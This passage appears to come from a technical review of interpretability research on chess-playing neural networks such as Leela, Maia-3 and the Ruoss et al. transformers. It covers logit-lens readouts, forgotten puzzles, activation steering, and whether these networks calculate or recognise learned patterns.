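LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Many modern transformers normalise only the copy of the vector that each component reads. The residual stream is then a plain running sum, and an experimenter can stop adding at any layer. Leela normalises the stream itself, twice in every layer:

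h′ = LN(α · h + attention(h))

h_next = LN(α · h′ + feedforward(h′))

The constant α is about 2.34 in a 15-layer network. A vector taken after layer 10 has not gone through eight of the rescalings that normally come before the policy head, so the head would receive it in the wrong form.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the remaining layers run, but set the outputs of their attention and feed-forward components to zero. The vector still goes through the later normalisations, with μ and σ recomputed for the shortened calculation. They also set the later biases β to zero, because these are contributions from later layers too. Keeping the biases changes the share of puzzles solved by no more than 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

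Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer to predict the network's final output. Such a decoder would be unsuitable here because its training penalises disagreement between a middle layer and the final output, which the study is meant to detect.

### Playing strength by layer

The team entered the intermediate policies in a tournament to measure how well they played. Each pair played 400 games from standard openings, and each policy always played its top-ranked move.

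| Policy read after | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| input, before any layer | 351 |
| layer 0 | 609 |
| layer 5 | 993 |
| layer 10 | 1,082 |
| layer 11 | 1,117 |
| layer 12 | 1,356 |
| layer 13 | 1,670 |
| layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly in the first layers, but by only 89 points between layers 5 and 10. The last four layers add almost 1,200 points. Versions of the same policies that played as bots on Lichess followed roughly the same pattern.

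The ranking of moves also settles late. In 10,000 positions from computer games, a layer's ranking of the moves typically has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. In GPT-2 models, by contrast, the rankings approach the final one at a nearly even pace.

The late improvement starts in layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target. The first version of the study points out this match. The match is at most suggestive, because layer 12 has 23 other heads and the largest single gain, 598 points, comes two layers later.

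### What a weak readout leaves out

The Elo figures seem to conflict with the patching results. At layer 10, the 3rd-move target square already holds information that strongly affects the final choice of move, yet the policy read from that layer plays weakly.

The running example shows how both can be true. The knight move's score depends only on f4 and g6, and the lens switches off the later attention that would bring information to those squares from h4. In a readout from layer 10, information still on h4 can affect only moves that start or end there. The low rating therefore shows that little useful information has reached the squares of the right moves by layer 10, but it is much weaker evidence of what the other squares hold.

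The same problem arises in language models. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that information a model uses later may not appear among the lens's top-ranked words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the lens assumes an intermediate vector is already in the format the output step expects. Similarly, a middle layer of Leela could hold a tactical result in a form that only a later feed-forward network converts into support for a move.

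A readout that ranks the correct move first can also mislead. An early layer may favor that move merely because it is a capture or a check, before the network has computed anything about what follows. The lens can show how support for a move rises and falls across layers, but finding the source of that support requires other experiments.

### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. To collect them, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the same 900,000 Lichess puzzles as the earlier work in a similar way. The weak network had to assign a probability below 5% to the correct move and above 70% to the opponent's reply. They excluded mates in one and required Leela to assign more than 50% to each of the player's later moves in the position where it is played.

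Filtering left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and the same filter left 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material drops below its starting value at some point. The correct line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of them. The lens also reveals forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and ages.

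The condition on later moves is meant to select lines within the network's ability. But Leela computes each position afresh, so meeting this condition does not show that the network represented those moves beforehand.

In one of these puzzles, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. Every other move loses. The table tracks the capture, another queen check, and the two quiet queen moves that end up ranked highest.

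| Read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) | Queen to d7 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning move leads from the first layer on, but such an early lead is poor evidence of calculation. Layer 0 also gives 24% to a queen capture on h2 that loses the queen, so it seems to favour captures in general. The change at layer 12 is more interesting because the winning capture climbs to 88% and the losing one falls to 3%, as one would expect if information about the mate had just become available. By layer 14, the winning move has fallen to 5.8%.

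Top rank is a coarse measure of whether a network has found a move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tracks the raw score of a single move through the layers of Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players. It avoids ranks because they also depend on how strongly the network suppresses the other moves. In one forgotten puzzle, the correct queen sacrifice ends at 35.99% and a pawn move at 36.12%, so the puzzle counts as forgotten because of a difference of 0.13 percentage points. More typically, the drop is real but incomplete, with the median probability of the correct move falling from 26% just before the last layer to 16% after it.

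The correct move still ranks first just before the last layer in 3,781 (44%) of the forgotten puzzles. In the others, it loses first place earlier, so the last layer does not cause all the failures.

### Look-ahead in puzzles the network fails

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. They had to adapt the patching experiment, which normally uses altered positions that reduce the correct move's probability to below 10%. In a forgotten puzzle, that probability may already be below 10%, so they instead required the alteration to lower the move's log odds by at least 1. After they removed puzzles in which the squares of interest overlap, 5,597 remained.

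Patching gives the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with large effects at the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The team counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the 3rd-move target lowered the correct move's log odds by more than the 95th percentile for patches on random squares. By this measure, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the puzzles, compared with the 5% expected for a random square.

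Cutting the link in L12H12 from the 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target lowers the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles, much as it does in solved ones. In 61.6% of cases, cutting this one attention entry has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the queen puzzle, it lowers the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The link was therefore still supporting the winning move in the final output, even though the network preferred another move.

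Probes are 79% accurate on forgotten puzzles and 90% accurate on solved ones. For the forgotten puzzles, the experimenters gave the probe the target square of the correct first move, because the network's own choice would have given it the wrong square. Probes on a randomly initialised network also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is probably due to harder puzzles rather than weaker look-ahead.

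The double cut in L12H12 and L13H3 tested whether the correct move's intermediate lead depended on look-ahead. It removed that lead in 44.4% of the puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead. Across all 3,781 puzzles in which the correct move leads just before the last layer, it did so in 32.2%, against 8.4% for the control. The 44.4% and 32.2% figures are lower bounds, but in most of these puzzles the experiment does not show that the correct move led because of look-ahead.

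### A late shift towards safe moves

If information about the winning line is present and still has an effect, something else must be lowering the network's preference for its first move. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers favour safe play. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move.

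To measure the shift, they borrowed concepts from Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016 that evaluated positions with hand-written terms such as king safety. For a concept c, a position s and a layer ℓ, they computed

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, and s_m is the position after that move. The result is the average change in the concept when moves are drawn from that policy. For example, the value for the player's king safety is high if the layer gives most of its probability to moves that shelter the player's king.

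Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Lin and colleagues similarly suggested that the newer BT4 network misses the mate in one because it overvalues defence.

The shift is an average over ordinary positions, where it may well be an improvement, since the same layers add most of the network's strength. Sacrifices usually fail, so a preference against them will be right far more often than wrong. Even on the filtered puzzles, the last layer corrects more choices than it spoils. It loses the correct move in 3,781 puzzles in the forgotten set, but finds it in about 5,500 puzzles in the solved set that the policy one layer earlier gets wrong.

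### Steering against the preference

A correlation between safer moves and lost solutions does not show that one causes the other, so the team tried to reverse the preference. They calculated which small change to the activations at a given layer would most increase a concept's value in the final policy, and averaged it over all squares and 10,000 positions from ordinary games. This gives one direction v, of length 1, for each concept and layer. They then added it to the vector on every square:

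h_steered = h + α · (average length of h) · v

In this formula, α is the steering strength, not the constant in Leela's layers. A negative α makes the network put less weight on the concept.

The best setting reduces the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. It raises the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solves 519 puzzles it had missed but fails 129 it had solved. It also recovers 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose the setting.

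The team chose steering strengths on half of the general puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. They tested 50 random directions the same way, and these did substantially worse. When the search covered all of Stockfish's concepts and all layers, the selected concept was related to safety in every split. So the improvement is not due to lucky selection or to disturbing the network in an arbitrary direction.

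A more serious worry is that steering only makes the network play more captures and checks. Puzzle solutions often involve both, so this bias would raise the score without undoing any specific override. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves, and compared this with how well steering on the concept works. The two were moderately correlated, at 0.37 for one measure of success and 0.45 for another. Steering on three of the four safety concepts still works better than this relationship predicts, while steering on the fourth, the player's own king safety, works only slightly better than predicted.

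Steering solves 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the total of 519, these rates imply that roughly 240 of the gained puzzles had never been solved at any layer. The lens may have missed solutions that the network held in another form, or steering may work partly by making bold moves more likely, whether or not the network had found them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second is hard to dismiss because the push is half the average length of a square's vector.

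Steering much earlier in the network provides better evidence for an override. Pushing layer 2 towards attacks on the opponent's king raises the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovers, support for the correct move stays close to its usual course through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appears in the last layer, which now lowers support for the correct move in only 32% of those puzzles. The early push therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the last layer's suppression of the correct move, rather than by helping the network build up the solution sooner.

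### Whether training asked for the safe move

Leela is trained to match the search's visit counts, not to solve puzzles. If the search also favored the quiet moves, the network would only be doing what it was trained to do. To check, the team ran the search used in training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle.

The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have been this distribution of visits, which almost always favors the solution. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy just before the last layer was closer to that target than the final policy was. The network probably overrides the solution because of a preference that suits most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong.

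In the full engine, search recovers most of the forgotten solutions. When limited to eight positions, the engine finds the first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, or 75.3% if it uses the policy from one layer earlier. At 800 positions, the figures are 97.8% and 98.6%.

### Overridden or outweighed

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that "the model computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". Their experiments strongly support the narrower claim that information about a later move can be present in the network and can raise the probability of the right move without leading the network to choose it. The queen puzzle is a clear example, and the patching results suggest there are thousands like it.

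The larger claim, that the network had worked out the win and then discarded it, is hard to reconcile with the value head's output. The value head reads all 64 squares, but it gives an average winning chance of only 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move is played, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the queen puzzle, the winning chance rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. Any information the network has about the mate before the capture does not lead the value head to give a high winning chance.

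The team's explanation is that the value head reflects the moves the policy is likely to play. Averaging the value after each move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct figure. The two outputs therefore agree, but this does not show that the network had calculated a win. Leela's training games used search, which nearly always finds the solution, so an accurate forecast of those games would rate most of these positions as wins.

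The evidence therefore fits the idea that look-ahead adds support for a move, other considerations add or remove support, and the total determines the choice. "Override" describes puzzles like the queen capture, where a lead of 88% disappears in two layers. In other puzzles, the correct move may have led for simpler reasons, and look-ahead may have added too little support to keep it in front. Because other considerations also contribute, finding look-ahead in a solved puzzle does not show that look-ahead decided the move.

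Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the components that implement the safety preference. Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever concepts the network uses, and the analysis applies them one move ahead. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on just one. They also cannot tell whether the late reversals come from chess or from Leela's unusual placement of layer normalisation, because there is no Leela network with the more common placement to compare.

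## How chess networks play in unfamiliar positions

Most of the experiments on Leela's activations used positions from ordinary games, which resemble its training data. How a network plays in unusual positions provides a different kind of evidence. Calculating a line requires only the rules of chess and some evaluation of the final position, so a network that calculates should do so almost as well in unusual positions as in familiar ones. A network that relies on learned patterns should get worse as positions look less like its training examples. If a network finds a forced mate by calculating, its value head should also predict a win.

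Neither prediction necessarily holds, because learned rules can be general enough to cover new positions, and look-ahead might depend on components that work well only in familiar ones.

### Composed problems

In September 2024, p.b., a user of the forum LessWrong, tested both predictions on Leela. In earlier comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. had argued that Leela might only recognise multi-move patterns, and had proposed a thought experiment. In it, a network learns to predict the best move and also whether a position contains a forced mate, but one type of mate is missing from the examples for the second task. A network that calculates could still play through the moves it knows and determine that they end in mate. A rougher version of this comparison is possible in Leela without new training, because its policy picks a move and its value head forecasts the result.

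For the test, p.b. used hand-composed problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess composition association. Such problems rarely look like positions from games, and their composers try to make the first move hard to guess.

| Selection | Problems left |
|---|---|
| all problems collected | 193,704 |
| normal rules, and Stockfish confirms the solution | 54,424 |
| only one move wins | 1,895 |

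The last step matters because White is often so far ahead in composed problems that almost any move wins. The solver's task is to find the fastest mate, but Leela was not trained to win quickly. In 1,274 of the 1,895 remaining problems, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves.

Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of the problems. Random guessing would solve about 3%, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves. But two other results did not fit what p.b. expected from a network that calculates. Leela solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, although longer mates are harder for people and for chess engines that search. Its predicted chance of winning was also low, about 40% in the mates it solved and 30% in those it missed, and this prediction hardly changed with the length of the mate.

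Leela's predicted chance of a White win depended on material. In the problems Leela solved, this chance fell to about zero when White was far enough behind, although White wins in all of them. According to p.b., Leela detects attacking chances in a position without working out the winning line.

The result on length is the weaker of the two, and p.b. offers a reason for it. The composer of a short problem has few moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move has to be the surprising one. The length of a composed mate is therefore a poor guide to how hard its first move is to find. On mates from Lichess, the newer Leela network BT4 shows the opposite trend with length.

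The low winning chances are harder to reconcile with look-ahead. If Leela had seen the mate in every problem it solved, its forecast should have been close to 100%. Suppose it forecasts 100% when it sees the mate and 30% otherwise, as in the problems it misses. An average of 40% on the solved problems would then mean that it sees the mate in about one in seven of them. Those problems should form a separate group with forecasts near 100%, but p.b. found no such jump in confidence.

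### Lucky first moves

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela. It would then often pick the right first move because the move looked natural, without having identified why it worked, and so would be expected to estimate a low chance of winning. His team's weak-network filter was meant to exclude such cases.

The composed problems had no such filter. Although p.b. had considered one, it seemed open to the obvious objection that the test would select puzzles that small networks are bad at and then show that a larger network is bad at them too.

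The value head's results on Lichess puzzles support Jenner's explanation. In the filtered puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, the gap in Leela's average estimate of its winning chance between solved and forgotten puzzles was about four times as large as in the composed problems. Leela's move choice and its forecast therefore agree much better on positions closer to its training data. This suggests that the composed problems are a poor guide to what happens in the puzzles used for the patching experiments. It does not show that Leela calculates, since familiar patterns could inform both outputs.

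The two also disagree less than it first appears. p.b. concedes that the results are consistent with a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps, but considers it ruled out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's success. Jenner finds "ruled out" too strong for such an unusual set of problems, but he thinks it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead.

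As a further test, p.b. suggested finetuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A general procedure for looking ahead should adapt quickly to the new goal, while patterns learned from games between opponents should help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly through knowledge closer to pattern recognition. If he is right, fast learning would not show which explanation is correct. In p.b.'s view, too, the result would be hard to interpret.

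### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Leela learned from its own searches, whereas Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained transformers on evaluations from another engine, Stockfish 16. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave about 15 billion examples, each with a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after that move.

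The network receives a position s and a candidate move a, and divides its probability among 128 ranges of winning chance. If z_i is the winning chance that stands for range i, the network's estimate for the move is

Q(s, a) = Σ_i P(z_i | s, a) · z_i

The program chooses a move by running the network once for each legal move and picking the move with the highest Q. This takes about 30 forward passes, compared with one for Leela's policy. The program never runs the network on positions after the opponent's reply, so any look-ahead beyond the candidate move has to happen within a single forward pass.

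| Player | Layers | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 8 | 2007 | 85.5% |
| 136 million parameters | 8 | 2224 | 92.1% |
| 270 million parameters | 16 | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | | 2706 | 99.1% |

Against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. They suggest several reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost games and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

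Memorised positions cannot explain the puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle set also appear in the training data. But the puzzles come from the same site as the training games, so most of the positions are new but not unusual. As with Leela, solving a whole puzzle does not show that the network represented the later moves when it chose the first.

Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced mate the same label, a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. A network can learn from this label to recognise that a position is won, but is not rewarded for representing how far away the mate is. In one game, the smallest network chose a mate in five over a mate in three. When several winning moves are rated equally, the program can also switch between plans and fail to win.

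### Do more layers help?

A transformer runs each layer once, so working through a line of moves step by step would use up layers at each step. Ruoss and colleagues therefore tested whether deeper networks play better. They built networks with different numbers of layers and adjusted the width to keep the number of parameters constant.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% |
| 4 | 76.2% |
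| 8 | 81.3% |
| 16 | 80.4% |

In a comment on the post by Jenner and colleagues, the writer gwern took this result as a sign that look-ahead in such networks is shallow. In gwern's view, gains stop at about 8 layers because a network that runs each layer only once has trouble learning to plan further. The first version of the paper says performance seems to level off at around 8 layers, but the revised version of October 2024 changes this to around 16.

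These figures are not enough to determine where the limit lies. They come from 1,000 puzzles, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between 8 and 16 layers is within the noise. The networks are also small, with about 9 million parameters. At a fixed size, a deeper network has to be narrower, which may offset any benefit from the extra layers.

The larger networks both use 1,024 numbers per token, but one has 8 layers and 136 million parameters, while the other has 16 layers and 270 million. The 16-layer network solved 93.5% of puzzles, compared with 92.1% for the 8-layer one, and its Elo rating was 75 points higher. Gains in the larger networks therefore continued past eight layers, although the doubled parameter count may be responsible for them.

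Even a clear plateau would be weak evidence about look-ahead. It could mean that the network cannot learn to look further ahead, or that eight layers are enough to look ahead the few moves that most puzzles need. Extra layers might also improve the network's evaluation of quiet positions without affecting look-ahead.

### Extra queens and shuffled pieces

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 528 million of the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had prepared, each labelled only with Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed, and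 on stranger ones.

The network found the whole solution to 58.8% of 1,000 familiar puzzles and 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles with the excluded kinds of pieces. The difference of 4.1 points is less than twice its standard error of about 2.2, so it could be due to chance. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.4 moves rather than 3.7, which may have made them a little easier for the network.

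This is good evidence that the network does not need to have been trained on a similar set of pieces. It is weaker evidence of calculation, because an extra queen does not make the tactic new. A third queen may be far from the pieces involved in the tactic, or it may take part in a mate that the network learned from positions with one queen. Testing for calculation would require removing a type of tactic from the training data while keeping the usual sets of pieces.

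Other positions caused larger drops. The table gives the share of legal moves and how often the network's move matched Stockfish's choices.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
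| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Mészáros and colleagues made up the boards in the last row to find the network's limits. White has a king, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, and Black has only a king. The network still made a legal move nine times out of ten, but its choices look close to random. By a rough count, White has about 70 legal moves on an average board of this kind, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and be among its top ten about 14% of the time.

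A program that calculated even a short way ahead should do well here, because White's overwhelming force allows many quick mates. The collapse is therefore evidence against the network using a general procedure that works on any board. But the measure suits these positions poorly, because a move can be winning without being among Stockfish's top ten. A fairer test would count how often the network plays the fastest mate, or at least keeps a forced mate.

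The network's agreement with Stockfish also needs careful interpretation in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. According to Mészáros and colleagues, both Stockfish and the network ignore pawn moves of a single square, which leaves only 12 opening moves. A random pick from those 12 would be among Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% is only slightly better than chance. Its 22.7% match with Stockfish's first choice is more informative, because random picking would give about 8%.

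Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against five weakened levels of Stockfish. It ranked between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960, where its rating relative to level 2 was about 240 points lower. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the drop was not simply due to a lack of memorised openings; the network also played worse in the middlegames that follow from unusual starting positions.

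The network showed no such drop on Lichess, where it played both people and programs. Its rating there was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, each with an uncertainty of about 50 points. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they too play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. But people do look ahead, so if they lose as much strength in Chess960 as the network does, a loss relative to Stockfish does not show that a player never looks ahead.

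The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished last in the Horde tournament but won 107 of its 500 games. Black's goal is new to the network, so a poor result could come from pursuing the wrong goal as much as from a lack of calculation.

These results come from a weak network, whose rating of 1550 was higher than those of only 48.5% of players on Lichess. Leela's T82 network reached 2306 in the same type of fast game. Part of the weakness probably comes from training on best moves alone. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks trained only on the best move were more than 250 Elo points weaker than those trained on evaluations, even with equal numbers of examples. A stronger network might be less sensitive to unfamiliar boards.

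Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied the stronger 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues. They write that it falls towards amateur level in Chess960, though they give no game results. They trained probes on standard positions to detect six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre and a well-placed knight that enemy pawns cannot drive away, then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. The best method's accuracy was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than on standard positions, depending on the idea.

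Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But a probe can fail on new positions because it learned features specific to its training examples, even if the network represents the idea equally well in both games. The six ideas are also long-term features of a position, and a network could represent them poorly while still calculating a forced line correctly.

### Skill settings in Maia-3

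Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 to predict the moves people made in blitz games on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. It did not learn from a search or from an engine's evaluations. The largest version has 79 million parameters and predicts the exact move 57.1% of the time. Maia-3 sometimes has to predict mistakes, so its training rewards good calculation only to the extent that players of a given strength calculate well.

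The network receives the ratings of both players as part of its input. It turns a rating k into a vector that lies between two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A researcher can therefore make the same network play like a beginner or a master without changing its weights. Litman used this in September 2026 to study which layers matter at each skill level. The version he used has 23 million parameters, 8 layers and 16 attention heads per layer.

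For a given move, Litman removed one head's output at a time and recorded how far the move's raw score changed in either direction. If m_ℓ is the sum of these changes for the heads in layer ℓ, the average depth of the computation is

depth = Σ_ℓ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ_ℓ m_ℓ

If layers 2 and 6 each contribute half the effect, for example, the depth is 4. If layer 6's share grows to three quarters, the depth rises to 5.

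The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once, so the opponent must save the king and lose the queen. Litman compared settings from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, using only positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every setting. Between the lowest and highest settings, the depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. For all four pieces, the depth increased at each of the 18 steps.

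Litman's other measurements make it unlikely that the network shows this pattern because it looks further ahead at higher settings. Depth also increased for quiet moves and for blunders that lose a piece. For the blunders, it increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network was less likely to play them at higher settings. Part of the shift is therefore a general effect of the skill setting, unrelated to tactics.

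To separate the two, Litman subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position from the shift for the solution.

| Type of solution | Extra shift in layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

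The estimated shift is lower for mate in three than for mate in one, although the intervals overlap. If the deeper layers calculated longer lines, mate in three should show the larger shift. Sacrifices show no clear shift, even though patching found the strongest look-ahead effects in Leela for that tactic. Knight forks show by far the largest shift, and a network can recognise a fork from the current positions of the king and queen.

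The heads behind the shift also suggest specialised recognition. One head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at every setting. Two others, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, contribute four to eight times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest, and together account for about 30% of the total effect on knight forks. The layer 5 head appears to link a valuable piece with squares from which a knight could fork it and another piece. Litman compares the shift with the finding that stronger human players plan further ahead, but layer numbers don't measure how many moves ahead the network looks.

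Even a single head's role is easy to misread from its effect. Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), an earlier study, examined another head in Maia-3 that at first seemed to detect knight forks. Further tests showed that it mainly lowers the scores of pointless knight moves. The depth measure ignores the direction of each change, so it counts suppressing a move the same as supporting one.

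### Tests for future moves outside Leela

None of these studies directly tests whether a network represents moves it has yet to play. The studies that do, by Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, Sandmann and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues (who use a different method), all use Leela networks. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a chess transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations or on human moves, so it is unknown whether the representations found in Leela depend on training a network to reproduce the results of a tree search.

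Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, studied a different kind of chess network, which reads a game as a list of moves and never receives the board. The model was built like GPT-2 small and trained to continue records of human games. They used the logit lens to find the layer at which its prediction settles. By layer 9 of 12, the scores were already very similar to the final ones, but the top move often emerged only in the last three layers. They suggest that the late layers may handle long-term strategy, but did not test this. Their 1,000 games were cut off in the opening, where there are few forced lines to look for.

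*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) is the closest intervention study outside Leela. It examines how the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues represents absolute pins, in which a piece cannot legally move because it shields its king from attack. A probe on the network identified pins much better than probes on an untrained copy or on the bare board. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with pins also changed the network's evaluations.

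Two checks weakened that result. A different direction, for the broader situation of a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect when the experimenters applied it with equal strength. The predicted range of winning chance also changed often, but the recommended move rarely did. Because a pin is a feature of the current position, even a result that passed both checks would not have shown look-ahead. The study does show that a test for future moves in this network would need to control for related features of the position and check whether the recommended move changes.

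Such a test would have to differ from the one on Leela. The network of Ruoss and colleagues has a token for each square, so an experimenter could enter the knight move to g6 as the candidate, patch the token for h4, and see whether the estimated winning chance falls. But this network's output comes from only the last token of the input, so information about the rook's mate need not pass through g6 and might gather on that last token instead.

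Maia-3 would be easier to test because, like Leela, it keeps one vector per square and scores each move from its source and target squares, so the patching experiment could be reused almost unchanged. Its skill setting would also allow a comparison that isn't possible with Leela. If Maia-3 imitates stronger players partly by looking further ahead, then in puzzles where it prefers the correct move at both 700 and 2500, patching the target square of the third move should impair its choice of move more at 2500.

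## Calculation or learned patterns: what the evidence can decide

Finding the same patching effects in Maia-3 would show that a network can develop them without training on search results. It would not explain how the network gets the information it stores on the squares of future moves. The network may calculate the line in each position, or it may have learned which squares need to be free for each tactic. In the comments on the 2024 post by Jenner and colleagues, the commenter p.b. argued for learned patterns, and Jenner replied at length.

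### Learning when the sacrifice works

p.b. describes look-ahead as a general procedure built on two skills that are fairly easy to learn, predicting moves and evaluating positions. A network that uses this procedure evaluates the positions its predicted moves lead to.

Multi-move pattern recognition skips these steps. In the running example, a network could learn from many games that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-column. At first the network would also choose the sacrifice in positions where it fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

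Such a network also has to check h4. If an experimenter damages the information there, the network can no longer detect whether the rook will be able to use the square, and its support for the knight move falls. This would happen even if the network had never played through the line. In p.b.'s view, the methods Jenner and colleagues used therefore cannot separate the two explanations "even in principle". The network's correct answers already show that it processes the relevant information, and p.b. says the explanations differ in "how it got there".

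The same objection applies to the other experiments. The altered copy of the running puzzle, with h6 occupied, is the kind of exception a pattern recogniser would have to learn. Leela may have learned more of these exceptions than the weak network that helped to select the copies. The head L12H12 could be moving the result of a check on h4 to the square where the policy head uses it.

Jenner told Filan that his team could think of no explanation for the size of these effects except that the network considers future moves, but that it was hard to be sure no other existed. Learned patterns are a serious alternative, though that account does not predict where the effects appear. A pattern recogniser could combine the several conditions the sacrifice depends on in almost any layer and on almost any square. But in thousands of puzzles with different tactics, the important information collects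 on the target square of the 3rd move and stays there until late in the network. This makes an arbitrary checklist for each tactic less likely, but it is compatible with learned patterns organised around the squares of future moves.

### Jenner's continuum

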